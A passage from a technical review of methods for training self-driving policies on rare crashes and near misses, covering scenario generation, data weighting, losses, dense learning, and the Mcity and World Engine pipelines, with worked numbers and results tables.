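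### Describing a crash to a language model

Language models let engineers ask for a scenario in words instead of designing a danger score. *Learning from the Unseen* (Guan, Liao et al., 2026) used them to add crash videos to a dashcam dataset. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, first described the conditions in the existing videos so that the new ones would have similar weather and surroundings.

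A language model then received a type of crash, a road map and possible start and end points, and wrote a path for each vehicle. The paths of the colliding vehicles had to cross, and the crash had to happen within 30 degrees of the direction the dashcam faced. People discarded clearly unreasonable results, and a diffusion model turned the rest into video. Engineers could use the same approach to edit a recorded path, for example by asking the language model to make a driver brake a second later.

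These rules leave a lot for the human reviewers to catch. None of them limits acceleration, and two paths can cross without a crash if one vehicle arrives a second after the other. Guan and colleagues concentrated on maps of intersections and straight roads because over 70% of accidents happen there, so their generator mostly adds variety within common crash types.

### Video models that have seen only safe endings

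A driving world model generates video of what happens next, given the current camera image and a proposed path for the car. In principle, a policy could train on generated crashes without anyone getting hurt. This works only if the model generates a crash when the proposed path would lead to one.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this with 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, received a single image from shortly before the crash and the path the car took. When the image was from only half a second before the crash, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%.

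The paper attributes this to survivorship bias in the training data. Routine driving datasets do contain some dangerous situations, but almost only ones that somebody escaped. The models avoided the crashes in several ways:

- The car left the path it was supposed to follow, often by slowing or stopping. This was the most common error.
- The gap stopped closing because the other vehicle matched the car's speed or the scene froze.
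- The other road user swerved, changed speed or vanished.

In one scene generated by Vista, a van crossing the road faded away just before the car would have hit it. A policy trained on such videos could learn that driving towards a van is harmless.

The paper's own model learned from 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 dashcam clips, of which 6,194 showed crashes. Training gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users, since an important pedestrian may fill very few pixels. With half a second left before the crash, the model generated a collision in 86% of the crash scenes.

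The new model did not simply learn to associate dashcam footage with crashes. On 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, it generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 routine clips from nuScenes, no model generated collisions in more than 1%. But Vista and GEM differ from the new model in design as well as data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the accident videos.

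Engineers can also specify another road user's path and have the model render it. In 158 scenes, vehicles moved sideways by about 0.96 metres for every metre specified, and pedestrians by about 0.84 metres. A pedestrian who should step two metres into the road would move about 1.7 metres, so an intended collision could become a near miss that is still labelled as a collision. The video might still look convincing, and Zeng and Dong warn that greater visual fidelity does not necessarily make driving safer.

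### What training on generated scenarios achieved

Realistic scenarios are useful for training only if policies trained on them drive better. Stoler and colleagues tested this by training policies with reinforcement learning in 400 scenes from Waymo's recordings. They compared training on unaltered scenes with training on scenes altered by CAT, SEAL or GOOSE, a generator that uses reinforcement learning. The first three columns of figures show averages over seven test sets, and the last shows success on difficult scenes that no generator had altered.

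| Training scenes | Success | Crashes | Road exits | Success on difficult recorded scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% | 29.0% |
| GOOSE | 31.2% | 37.9% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% | 29.5% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 36.5% |

Training on CAT's scenes cut crashes by more than ten percentage points, but road exits rose by almost as much, so the success rate hardly changed. The policies seem to have learned to swerve away from other vehicles without learning to stay on the road. Policies trained on GOOSE's scenes did worse than those trained without any generated dangerous scenes.

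RCG helped mainly by reducing road exits. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 9.2%, with success rising by 3.6 percentage points with CAT and 3.0 with SEAL. On the difficult recorded scenes, RCG added 3.7 points to CAT and nothing to SEAL, and the standard deviation between training runs ranged from about 3 to 11 points. All these policies performed much worse than replaying the human's recorded path, which succeeded in 97% of the difficult scenes. Five of the seven test sets contained generated attacks, so the averages depend partly on how well training transfers between generators.

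The crash footage seems to have helped. Without it, the success rate of SEAL with RCG fell from 42.8% to 38.4%, slightly below that of SEAL alone.

Guan and colleagues tested a different skill, predicting crashes from dashcam video. They measured how long before the crash the warning came and average precision, which summarises how well the predictions separate crash videos from safe ones.

| Training data | Average precision | Average warning time |
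|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 85.8% | 4.11 s |
| 40% more, all generated | 90.1% | 3.71 s |
| 40% more, all real | 90.9% | 4.02 s |
| 40% of the originals replaced by generated videos | 83.8% | 3.40 s |

Generated videos produced most of the precision gain that extra real videos did, but they were a poor replacement for real data. They also shortened the warning time by 0.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s covers six metres.

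Guan and colleagues think the shorter warnings show that the model relied less on recurring visual patterns. This is plausible because crashes in these clips begin after 4.5 seconds on average, so a 4.11-second warning comes almost as soon as the video starts. But replacing real videos with generated ones shortened the warnings further and lowered precision, so a shorter warning is not necessarily an improvement.

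The evidence for the other generators is less direct. Yang and colleagues report that their policy improved during the alternating training, but they tested it against vehicles trained by the same method. NeuralNDE's results cover only realism.

The survivorship-bias study tested whether generated videos help a car choose between two proposed paths. In 200 difficult scenes where only one path succeeded, choosing with the new model scored 0.783 out of 1, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always picking the better path. In six trials with a pedestrian dummy, the new model favoured braking at every moment tested after the dummy began to cross, while Vista favoured it at 30% of those moments. These results are good evidence that realistic generated crashes help a car compare actions, but they do not show that a policy would learn from them. The model also takes 23 seconds to generate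 each video, which is far too slow for use while driving.

### Deciding which scenarios to keep

A generator can produce thousands of scenarios overnight, so developers need an automatic way to discard the bad ones. Four checks catch different faults. They test whether a scenario is physically possible, whether a competent driver could avoid the crash, how often the scenario would happen, and whether the collection already contains something like it. In the two cut-ins below marked 12 and 12.5 metres ahead, the other car is again 8 m/s slower.

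| Generated scenario | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A car moves over a full 3.5 m lane in 0.5 s | Reject | It would need a sideways acceleration of 56 m/s² |
| A pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car doing 15 m/s | Reject, unless the driver could have slowed earlier | After a half-second reaction, the car would need to brake at 45 m/s² |
| A car drives the wrong way along a motorway | Keep, marked as very rare | It is possible and often avoidable, but seldom happens |
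| A car cuts in 12 m ahead | Keep | After a half-second reaction, braking at 4 m/s² is enough |
| The same car cuts in 12.5 m ahead | Reject | It is almost identical to the previous scenario |

The physical check should cover every road user, because generators usually alter the other vehicles. Limits on acceleration and turning catch impossible manoeuvres. Generated video also needs a check that an object detector finds each object where it should be, which would catch the vanishing van and the pedestrian who does not step out far enough.

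The avoidability check identifies scenarios that offer no recovery for the policy to learn. It can be run by having a computer driver attempt the scenario or by searching for a safe path. STRIVE, a generator used in the survivorship-bias study, pairs each dangerous path with a solution that avoids the conflict. But a search that knows in advance what the other car will do can make a scenario look easier than it is, so the check should use only information the policy could observe.

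The test should also begin well before the danger appears. A car already doing 15 m/s cannot avoid the pedestrian in the table, but a careful driver might have slowed to 5 m/s beside a parked van that blocked the view, and would then need to brake at only 1.7 m/s². Starting the test when the pedestrian appears would lose a useful lesson about slowing down near hidden spaces.

Frequency matters because a policy that meets an aggressive driver in every training scene may swerve or brake for harmless drivers. CAT's extra road exits are consistent with this, although the experiment did not vary how often attacks occurred. Developers can estimate a scenario's frequency from crash records or a simulator such as NeuralNDE. Storing that estimate with the scenario is better than rejecting every rare scenario, because the purpose of generating scenarios is to cover rare dangers.

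The check for variety detects when a generator produces mostly a few types of scenario. Suppose cut-ins and sudden braking are equally common in recorded traffic, but every cut-in gets a danger score 5 points higher than sudden braking does. Guided sampling multiplies a scenario's probability by e^(w × danger score). With w = 0.2, cut-ins make up 73% of the output. With w = 1, they make up over 99%, and a batch of 1,000 scenarios contains about seven examples of sudden braking. Each cut-in could pass the other three checks, so developers can find the fault only by examining the whole batch.

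Removing near-duplicates does not fully solve this, because the remaining scenarios may still all be of one type, such as cut-ins. Developers can set a quota for each failure type and guide the generator towards each one separately, but only for types they have thought of. RCG has a similar limitation because it favours paths that resemble known unsafe behaviour, so it may miss a danger unlike anything in its collection.

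## Weighting rare examples and training on the mixture

By this stage a developer has a lot of ordinary driving data, a few recorded near misses, and as many synthetic ones as the generator can supply. The proportions used in training affect both how much the policy learns about danger and how it drives in ordinary conditions.

### Filling a batch

Suppose there are 1,000 near-miss frames and 1,000,000 ordinary ones. A uniformly drawn batch of 256 frames contains 0.26 near-miss frames on average, and about 77% of batches contain none. Oversampling fixes this by drawing near-miss frames more often. If they make up 20% of every batch, each batch has about 51.

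The drawback is that training uses every near-miss frame 250 times by the time it has used every ordinary frame once. The near-miss frames are also less varied than their number suggests. At 54 frames per event, as in the distracted driver's approach to the queue, 1,000 frames come from fewer than 20 events. A large network can memorise 20 events, including details such as the colour of the car ahead.

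Synthetic frames reduce the repetition, but they need their own quota. If 100,000 of them shared a pool with the 1,000 recorded near-miss frames, the generator would supply 99% of the rare frames in each batch, including whatever faults it has. Splitting the 20% equally avoids that:

| Source | Frames available | Share of batch | Frames per batch | Uses of each frame per pass through the ordinary data |
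|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1,000,000 | 80% | 204.8 | 1 |
| Recorded near misses | 1,000 | 10% | 25.6 | 125 |
| Synthetic near misses | 100,000 | 10% | 25.6 | 1.25 |

The share of dangerous scenes in published training mixtures varies widely. *Adv-BMT* (2025) adds one generated collision scene for every recorded scene, so half the training scenes are dangerous. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tried shares of about 10% and 25%.

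Whatever the mixture, developers need to set aside their test events before they copy or alter anything. Otherwise, a variant of a test event can end up in the training data and make the policy look better than it is. This mistake is common in other fields. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of a popular oversampling method, estimates that 37% of the method's applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it. The review also describes an investigation of more than 20 studies that predicted preterm births. Their near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split before resampling.

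### Correcting inflated probabilities

Raising the near-miss share to 20% changes the odds of danger in the data from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 4, a 250-fold increase. A model that outputs the probability of danger will learn the inflated rate. According to the review by Intharah and colleagues, the same effect was found in medical risk models by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, where rebalanced logistic regression models strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome.

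Importance weights correct this during training. Each frame's loss gets a weight equal to the frame type's natural share divided by its share in the batch:

near-miss weight = 0.000999 / 0.2 ≈ 0.005

ordinary weight = 0.999 / 0.8 ≈ 1.249

The 51 near-miss frames in a batch now count for as much as 0.26 frames, exactly as near misses would in a uniform batch. Training is steadier because every batch carries a little information about near misses, whereas previously about one batch in four carried a lot. But the weights also cancel the extra emphasis on near misses, so a developer who wants that emphasis can't apply them in full.

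The alternative is to train without the weights and correct the output. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that Bayes' rule can make this correction without retraining. In this example, the correction divides the predicted odds by 250.

| Model's output | Corrected probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 28% |

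The formula is exact only if the near misses in training differ from those on the road only in how common they are. Random copies meet that condition, at least on average, but synthetic near misses generally do not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the formula on five tabular datasets after adding synthetic examples. The formula left the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, roughly unchanged, at 0.096 compared with 0.090 before. Fitting a correction to real examples kept out of training reduced the error to 0.026.

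A driving team would therefore need a separate set of recordings with events at their natural frequencies. Collecting 100 near-miss frames takes about 100,000 frames at these rates, and those 100 might come from only two events, so a trustworthy correction needs far more data. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's outputs, is a common correction after developers discard ordinary examples to balance the data, but Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that it is not automatically valid in that case.

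A policy that outputs a single braking value can exaggerate in the same way, and it has no probability to correct. Suppose 1,000 ordinary frames and 10 near-miss frames all show a car in the next lane drifting towards the line. In the ordinary frames the car stays in its lane and the driver does nothing, while in the near misses it is about to cut in and the target is to brake at 4 m/s². If the frames look alike, a policy trained with squared error brakes at 0.04 m/s². If each near-miss frame is counted 250 times, the policy brakes at 2.9 m/s² for every drifting car, although nearly all of them are harmless.

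### Interpolating between rare examples

Instead of repeating rare examples, a developer can create new ones between them. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, introduced the standard method. It takes a rare example xᵢ, picks one of its nearest rare neighbours xⱼ (usually from the closest five), and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

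Interpolating between two valid examples assumes that everything between them is also valid, which is often false for sensor data. Averaging two camera images, each showing a car, produces a double exposure with two half-transparent cars. Averaging two lidar scans can put points in empty air between the real surfaces.

Interpolating between trajectories can produce less visible errors. Suppose two drivers pass a stopped van on opposite sides, each with the centre of the car 2 metres from the centre of the van. If the van is 2 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, each driver clears it by 10 centimetres. A path interpolated between the two hits the van for 95% of the possible values of λ. A limit on acceleration wouldn't catch this, because the interpolated acceleration never exceeds the higher of the two original accelerations. The interpolated heading may also differ from the direction of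 travel, so that the car appears to slide sideways.

Interpolating between near misses can create inconsistencies even in a table of summary figures. If one near miss has a gap of 10 metres closing at 5 m/s and another has a gap of 20 metres closing at 15 m/s, their midpoint has a gap of 15 metres closing at 10 m/s. That gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, but interpolating the two recorded times directly gives 1.67 seconds.

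The evidence for SMOTE is mixed even where interpolation makes sense. In a benchmark of 104 tabular datasets, which Intharah and colleagues review, SMOTE made one older type of model better at ranking rare examples above common ones, raising its average score from 0.857 to 0.900. The gains mostly disappear with stronger models. In the review's own tests of two of these, adjusting the alarm threshold without changing the data worked better than SMOTE on a measure that balances false alarms against missed ones. The review also reports that SMOTE does poorly on data with many variables, which suggests it may not work well on camera images. For driving, the simulated and altered examples described earlier are safer, because engineers can check them against the road and the vehicle's limits.

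### Losses that emphasise hard cases

A developer can leave the data alone and change the loss. Focal loss, a common choice for classification, gives less weight to examples the model already gets right:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer and γ controls how sharply easy examples lose weight. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on all million ordinary frames, but only 10% on the 1,000 near-miss frames. With ordinary log loss (γ = 0), the ordinary frames add about 10,050 to the total and the near misses 2,303. With γ = 2, the ordinary frames add about 1 and the near misses 1,865.

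*AXE* (2026), a driving system, uses focal loss to classify the objects around the car. Using it on recorded actions is riskier, because it would add weight to mistakes such as the distracted driver's inaction unless engineers have already masked or relabelled them. Focal loss also distorts the model's predicted probabilities, so they may need recalibration.

Another approach first trains the model to interpret scenes using data in their natural proportions, then trains only the final classifier on a balanced set. Intharah and colleagues list this among the main methods for image recognition with many rare classes.

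### Dense learning

Dense learning goes further and removes uninformative moments from the gradient altogether. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, developed it for reinforcement learning, where the usual gradient estimate at each step is

q(s, a) · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and q estimates the total reward that follows. Dense learning multiplies this term by 1 if the situation is critical and by 0 if it is not. A situation is uncritical if every available action has the same expected outcome, v. For example, when a car is alone on a straight road, all its possible actions over the next second carry about the same crash risk.

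Dropping such a situation does not bias the estimate, because its contribution averages to zero over the policy's actions:

Σ π(a|s) · v · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = v · ∇Σ π(a|s) = v · ∇1 = 0.

The proof requires that the actions come from the policy being trained, or that weights correct for the difference. It also requires that the filter keep every critical situation. In practice, Feng and colleagues used an approximate measure of the chance of a crash within the next second or so. If such a measure misses a type of danger, the estimate is biased against learning about that danger.

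Under these conditions the variance never rises. If the squared gradient terms are about equally large in critical and uncritical situations, it falls to at most ρ times its usual value, where ρ is the share of situations that are critical. As with Liu and Feng's theorem, this assumption is most plausible early in training. In the demonstration by Feng and colleagues, the filter removed 99.3% of steps, which implies a variance about 99.3% lower early in training.

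In their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues trained the test traffic and left the vehicle under test unchanged. In the demonstration, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car and received a reward of 20 whenever the car crashed. The network learned to cause crashes when trained only on critical situations, but got stuck when trained on all the data. Feng and colleagues suggested that the near misses this traffic produces could speed up vehicle training, but left that for future work.

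The guarantee does not apply to behaviour cloning, where a policy trained from scratch without ordinary frames would not learn to follow a lane. Liu and Feng also warn against keeping only crashes, because the policy needs near misses to learn which actions succeed. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) applies a version of dense learning to a network that predicts danger, and keeps uneventful drives as negative examples.

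### Adding a reward to imitation

Imitation doesn't directly teach a policy how bad a collision is. A reward can, but a penalty for crashes alone is hard to learn from. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) explains that if a crash has probability p, the penalty must be much larger than 1/p to matter, which makes the variance much larger than 1/p too. For a one-in-a-million crash, both the penalty and the variance exceed a million.

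Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined a gentler reward with imitation at Waymo. Their policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)].

The first term is the expected reward R when the policy drives in simulation, with γ discounting later rewards. The second is the log-probability that the policy gives to human actions in the recordings, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but the reward is the main guide in unfamiliar situations.

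The collision part of the reward is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. Passing 40 centimetres from a parked car therefore lowers the reward by 0.6, even without contact. A similar penalty begins one metre inside the edge of the road. The policy can therefore learn from near misses long before it has a crash to learn from. The graded reward also led to fewer failures than a fixed penalty for actual collisions and road exits.

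Lu and colleagues started with over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They used a classifier to predict which ten-second segments would end in a collision or near miss if an existing planner drove them again. The table shows the percentage of segments with a collision or road exit after training on the hardest 10%. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Progress, all segments |
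|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6% |

The combined method reduced failures on the hardest 1% of segments by 38% compared with closed-loop imitation. Across all segments it did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered about 9 percentage points less distance. Some of the remaining failures may be artefacts of the simulator, where other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures, 15 occurred because the car had departed from the recording and another vehicle ran into it.

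Behaviour cloning did worse when trained on still harder data. Training on the hardest 1% of segments raised its failure rate on similarly hard segments from 5.79% to 7.66%, and on all segments from 3.64% to 6.85%. That training set was also only a tenth of the size, so the increases could be due to too little ordinary driving, too little data, or both.

Current systems more often use the two methods in sequence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes imitation followed by refinement with rewards, preferences between trajectories or a teacher's guidance. *AXE* follows this order, learning from recorded drives before it trains in a simulator built from real scenes. According to *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), imitation remains the dominant approach for policies that drive directly from raw sensor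 data, because reinforcement learning from such data is unstable and needs a great deal of experience.

Rendering realistic camera images for all that experience takes a lot of computation. *OPTED* (2026) therefore trains a teacher by trial and error in a simulator without images. A camera-based policy then learns to imitate the teacher in situations that the policy's own driving has led to. *DriveZero* (2026) also trains its camera-based planner on driving learned by reinforcement, and uses no human trajectories as targets at that stage. According to *OPTED*, no one has yet demonstrated reinforcement learning at the scale needed for superhuman driving from sensors.

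### Forgetting and over-caution

A policy refined on rare events can get worse at ordinary driving. It may forget skills, so that the car drifts on a bend it used to take smoothly or misreads a junction it used to handle. Or it may keep its skills but become too cautious, so that the car brakes for parked cars, leaves huge gaps and waits at a junction long after it could safely go. This caution can improve the collision score even as the driving gets worse, because a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit something.

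*RECALL* (2026) found that fine-tuning a robot policy only on newly collected recoveries caused forgetting, and success collapsed on tasks the robot had already mastered. Mixing the old data back in gave 95.6% success on those tasks and 49.2% on the tasks the new data covered. The recoveries were useful, but they covered too narrow a range of situations to maintain the robot's other skills.

This remedy, called replay, works only while the old data stay in use. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated parking agent moved from perpendicular to diagonal spaces. It could still park in perpendicular spaces while its memory of a million samples included some from that task, but it lost the skill as new samples replaced them. A small amount of replay may be enough. In *Frozen in Time* (2026), a 1% share of old data recovered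 over 65% of the lost performance, but the model was of fluid flow, so the figure can't be used to choose the share for driving.

In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner fully retrained with reinforcement learning was clearly over-cautious, scoring 0.99 out of 1 for collision avoidance but only about 0.81 for progress. Generated scenarios can contribute to over-caution. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that if the attacks are too hard to escape, the policy gets no useful signal about how to avoid an accident and falls back on timid driving. This is another reason to remove unavoidable crashes before training.

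Replaying ordinary driving helps here too, since it includes all the drifting cars that never cut in. A complementary remedy penalises the policy for moving away from the original one:

objective = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_original).

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original policy brakes 1% of the time on a clear road. If refinement raises that to 2%, the divergence is about 0.004, but at 20% it is about 0.43, over 100 times as large.

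The same penalty also applies to changes the developer wants. If the original policy brakes only 1% of the time when a child runs into the road and the new one brakes 99% of the time, the divergence is 4.5. Applying the penalty mainly to ordinary frames avoids much of this problem, provided the developer can tell which frames are ordinary.

Other ways of protecting old skills involve a similar trade-off. *Reinforced Refinement* also tested a method that limits how much the parameters most important for earlier driving can change. It reduced forgetting overall but left the largest share of hard cases unsolved. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) found that training only a small set of added parameters preserved more knowledge than retraining the whole model, but most models still got worse on rare scenes.

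Developers can catch both problems by testing on unaltered ordinary driving throughout refinement and scoring collisions, progress and unnecessary braking separately. In *MindDrive* (2025), performance peaked after two rounds of reinforcement learning in simulation. Further training cut the success rate from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributes to forgetting, so the developers used only two rounds.

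## Two pipelines followed from data to vehicle tests

Most experiments on rare failures test one step at a time, such as relabelling takeovers or generating cut-ins. Two projects from 2026 connect the steps, from finding dangerous events to testing a vehicle. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University trained a self-driving system on both crashes and near misses. World Engine finds recorded scenes in which a policy would have crashed and trains the policy in altered copies of them. Its developers also tried it on Huawei's driving system.

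### Adding near misses to crash data

Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, a press release, reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility, but a photo caption in the release gives the weaker "up to 90%". Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (2026), a notice dated 13 July, repeats the 90% figure without explaining it. Neither describes the network, the training method, the baseline or the safety measure. The study's article, published in *Nature Communications* earlier that year, may include these details.

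When tests reveal a fault, developers tend to add a lot of crash data to teach the system what not to do. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, said that training works better with both crashes and near misses, because in a near miss the vehicle got through a dangerous situation. The researchers generated these situations in simulation and gave them priority over routine driving, according to *Self-driving cars*, a summary by the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, which helped fund the study.

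Liu also said that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. In the earlier example with one dangerous event per million, only about one batch in 1,000 contained a dangerous event. If those events are crashes, about 63% of batches would contain a near miss at Liu's ratio.

That ratio is far higher than the 11 near-crashes per crash in the 100-Car study or the 1.7 in SHRP 2. The simulated traffic may be different, or the definition of a near miss may be looser, and the release gives no threshold. A looser definition produces more examples, but they resemble crashes less. If developers kept every event at a ratio of a thousand near misses per crash, crashes would make up only 0.1% of the dangerous examples, so they would probably need a separate quota.

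### The seesaw problem

Liu argues for changing the training data because of what he calls the seesaw problem. Developers find a fault and train on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same fault appears, or a completely new one. They could design a new network instead, but Michigan Engineering describes that as too slow and expensive.

A plausible cause is that one set of parameters controls the car's behaviour in every situation. Suppose a policy hits cars that cut in 8 metres ahead but avoids those that cut in at 15 metres by slowing gently. If developers train it only on the crashes, it may learn to brake hard for every cut-in, and at 15 metres the car behind may run into it. Adding the 15-metre near misses, with gentle braking as the target, would teach the policy to treat the two cases differently. Developers also replay ordinary driving to prevent forgetting, but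 these examples are closer to the failure, where a correction is most likely to change behaviour that was already right.

This explanation fits Liu's description, but the release contains no measurements of the seesaw. Measuring it would require crash counts for each failure type before and after each kind of training, because a total could hide an increase in one type. If cut-in crashes fell from 90 to 2 while merging crashes rose from 2 to 8, the total would still fall by 89%.

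Such a breakdown is possible at Mcity. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and sorted its crashes by type and by the difference in speed at impact. Comparing the same breakdown for a policy trained only on crashes and a policy trained on both crashes and near misses would show whether near misses reduce the seesaw.

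### What the 90% could mean

How much of the improvement came from near misses depends on the baseline. For example, a policy might crash in 100 of 1,000 tests before any special training and in 10 after training on crashes and near misses. If training on crashes alone would have reduced the figure to 20, adding near misses prevented only 10 of the 90 crashes avoided. If it would have reduced the figure only to 90, adding near misses prevented 80 of them. Both cases fit the announced 90% reduction, but that figure could also come from comparing the combined method directly with crash-only training. The press material gives no crash-only result.

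A percentage reduction also doesn't show how safe the vehicle was to begin with. In the Mcity assessment, Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. A 90% reduction would still leave such a system crashing about 100 times as often as a person. The near-miss study may have used a much better system, but its announcements don't name it.

"Tested at Mcity" is ambiguous too, because it can mean tested in a simulation of the track. The Autoware assessment, for example, ran about 3,500 episodes in an Mcity environment and took 936 hours on cloud servers. The announcements don't specify whether the 90% came from a physical car or how many tests it is based on.

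The tests were not independent of the training. Liu directs the facility, and he, Haowei Sun, Haojie Zhu and Shengyin Shen worked on both the near-miss study and the facility's safety assessment, which *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes. Experience with the test is useful for building a training method, but if similar software generated the traffic for training and testing, part of the improvement could come from learning how that traffic behaves. The announcements don't explain how the researchers chose the test scenarios.

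The release also mentions a 99.9% reduction in the miles needed for testing. That figure is separate from the new result and comes from the university's earlier work on faster testing, which produced dense learning. The Michigan announcement is a good reason to compare mixed training with crash-only training, but it isn't yet enough to expect a 90% gain elsewhere.

### Finding scenes the policy would fail

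*World Engine* (2026) reports its method and comparisons in much more detail. Its main experiments use nuPlan, a public dataset of real driving. The researchers first trained a base policy by imitation on about 50,000 short scenes. The policy receives images from eight cameras, builds a top-down representation of the surroundings, and chooses a path from a fixed list.

They then ran the policy on the same scenes to find its failures. In each scene, a simple simulator moved the car along the policy's planned path while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Scenes in which the car hit something or left the road went into the rare set, which contained 5,340 scenes, about one in ten.

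World Engine finds scenes that are dangerous for a particular policy, even if they were routine for the human driver. For example, a recorded driver slows gently as another car begins to move into her lane. A search for hard braking or a short time to collision would skip this scene, but World Engine keeps it if the policy plans to keep its speed and would hit the other car.

Like RefineDrive's search, this one misses close passes because it flags only collisions and road exits. Some of the flagged collisions may also be unrealistic, since the recorded traffic cannot react. The search also can't find a danger that no car in the fleet has recorded, which the paper lists as a limitation.

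### Turning one scene into many

Once the policy leaves the recorded path, the recorded camera images no longer match the car's position. World Engine therefore rebuilds each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents objects as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the position, shape, colour and opacity of the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images and lidar measurements. The software can then render the scene from a new position, fast enough for the policy to drive in it.

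The software models moving objects separately from the background, so it can shift the car that cuts in without rebuilding the street. The images get worse as the policy steers further from the original path, so the simulation could be least reliable during a hard swerve.

A diffusion model then generates new movements for the surrounding traffic. Engineers can fix another vehicle's destination, for example a point in the lane of the car the policy drives, and the model generates a cut-in that ends there. It might generate the same cut-in a second earlier, or one in which the other driver brakes after changing lanes.

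The guidance in the paper's methods section pushes overlapping vehicles apart, smooths their movements and pulls them towards the nearest lane, although the overview mentions steering this model towards near-collisions. In the nuPlan work, much of the danger therefore seems to come from the choice of starting scenes and destinations, while the guidance keeps the result plausible.

As the policy drives through these scenes, another filter selects moments to add to the training data, such as collisions, near misses and large departures from human driving. The final nuPlan set contained 31,508 frames, only about six for each rare scene, although the system can generate hundreds of variations of one scene.

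### Improving the policy without rewriting it

World Engine trains the policy on these frames with reinforcement learning. The reward covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. To limit forgetting, World Engine also mixes in recorded driving and keeps the policy close to the original one with the KL penalty introduced earlier, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

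For a single decision, the best new probability of an action is proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/λ). Suppose another car cuts in, and braking earns a reward of 1 while keeping speed earns 0 because it ends in a crash.

| Original probability of braking | New probability with λ = 0.5 | New probability with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% |

The penalty preserves confident mistakes as well as useful skills. With λ = 0.2, a policy that sometimes braked before training will nearly always brake afterward, but one that almost never braked will still usually crash.

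The policy can also choose only from a fixed list of paths. Reinforcement learning can make it choose a listed path more often, but can't add a suitable emergency swerve if the list lacks one.

### Which part of World Engine helped

The researchers tested the policy on 288 difficult scenes from a separate part of nuPlan. A run succeeded if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The closed-loop score also includes progress and other aspects of driving. The last column comes from an open-loop test on ordinary scenes.

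| Further training after imitation | Success, rare scenes | Progress, rare scenes | Closed-loop score, rare scenes | Open-loop score, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 | 85.6 |
| Imitation on recorded rare scenes | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 | 87.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded ordinary scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 | 87.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 | 88.5 |
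| Reinforcement learning on synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 | 82.6 |
| Reinforcement learning while driving in rebuilt rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 | 88.5 |
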